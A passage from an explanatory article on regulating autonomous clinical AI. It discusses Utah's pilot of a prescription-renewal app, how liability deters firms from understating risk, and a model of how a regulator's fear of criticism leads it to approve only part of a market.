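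The contract also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the app's outputs. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law, published on November 24, that would make companies responsible for clinical AI in the same way as healthcare providers, with no protection from malpractice claims.

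Liability reduces what a company gains by understating a risk it knows about. If its product is 8 times as dangerous as it told the regulator, it can expect 8 times as many claims. But a company that believes its own low estimate will expect few claims, just as the optimistic developer expected to pay little tax. Liability also doesn't deter damage beyond what a company can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues find that their two-stage rule still works when damage exceeds that limit, because the rule limits use before the harm occurs.

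### The cost of too much caution

Every stage delays the benefits of systems that were safe all along. In a Utah Department of Commerce press release, Doctronic's co-founder says that not taking medicines as prescribed causes more than $100 billion in avoidable medical costs a year. Easier prescription renewals could save only part of that, and the co-founder has a commercial interest in the claim. But a delay can still hurt patients, even though nobody can identify afterwards which of them the product would have helped.

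Regulators may also restrict a product for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator that expects critics to judge its decision once everyone knows how good the product is. The regulator can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, so it tries to minimize the worst criticism it could face. Let y be the share of the market it opens, H the harm from fully releasing the worst possible product, and B the benefit lost by fully refusing the best one. The worst criticism is yH if the product is bad and (1 − y)B if it is good. The regulator does best when the two are equal:

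yH = (1 − y)B, or equivalently y = B/(H + B).

If H is $300 million and B is $100 million, the regulator opens 25 percent of the market. Suppose the product really has a 90 percent chance of being the best possible one and a 10 percent chance of being the worst. Full release would then be worth $60 million on average, and the partial release $15 million. If critics notice only half of the lost benefits, the regulator opens 14 percent of the market.

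The same regulator can be too lenient. If the product had only a 50 percent chance of being good, refusing it would be best, but the regulator would still open 25 percent of the market to it. In the full model, firms can run trials and show the regulator only the favourable results. If critics also object to the cost of those trials, the regulator gives partial approval to a firm that shows no evidence. It may also refuse full approval to a firm that could prove its product is better than the existing ones.

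In the simpler model, the truth emerges at the same time whatever the regulator decides, so the regulator learns nothing from a partial release. Malladi suggests that fear of criticism may explain why officials support limited trials even when they learn little from them. Utah's pilot differs, at least on paper, because Nolla must meet stated targets before it can expand. Other regulators could show that their stages serve a purpose by announcing in advance which results would lead them to expand or stop a release.
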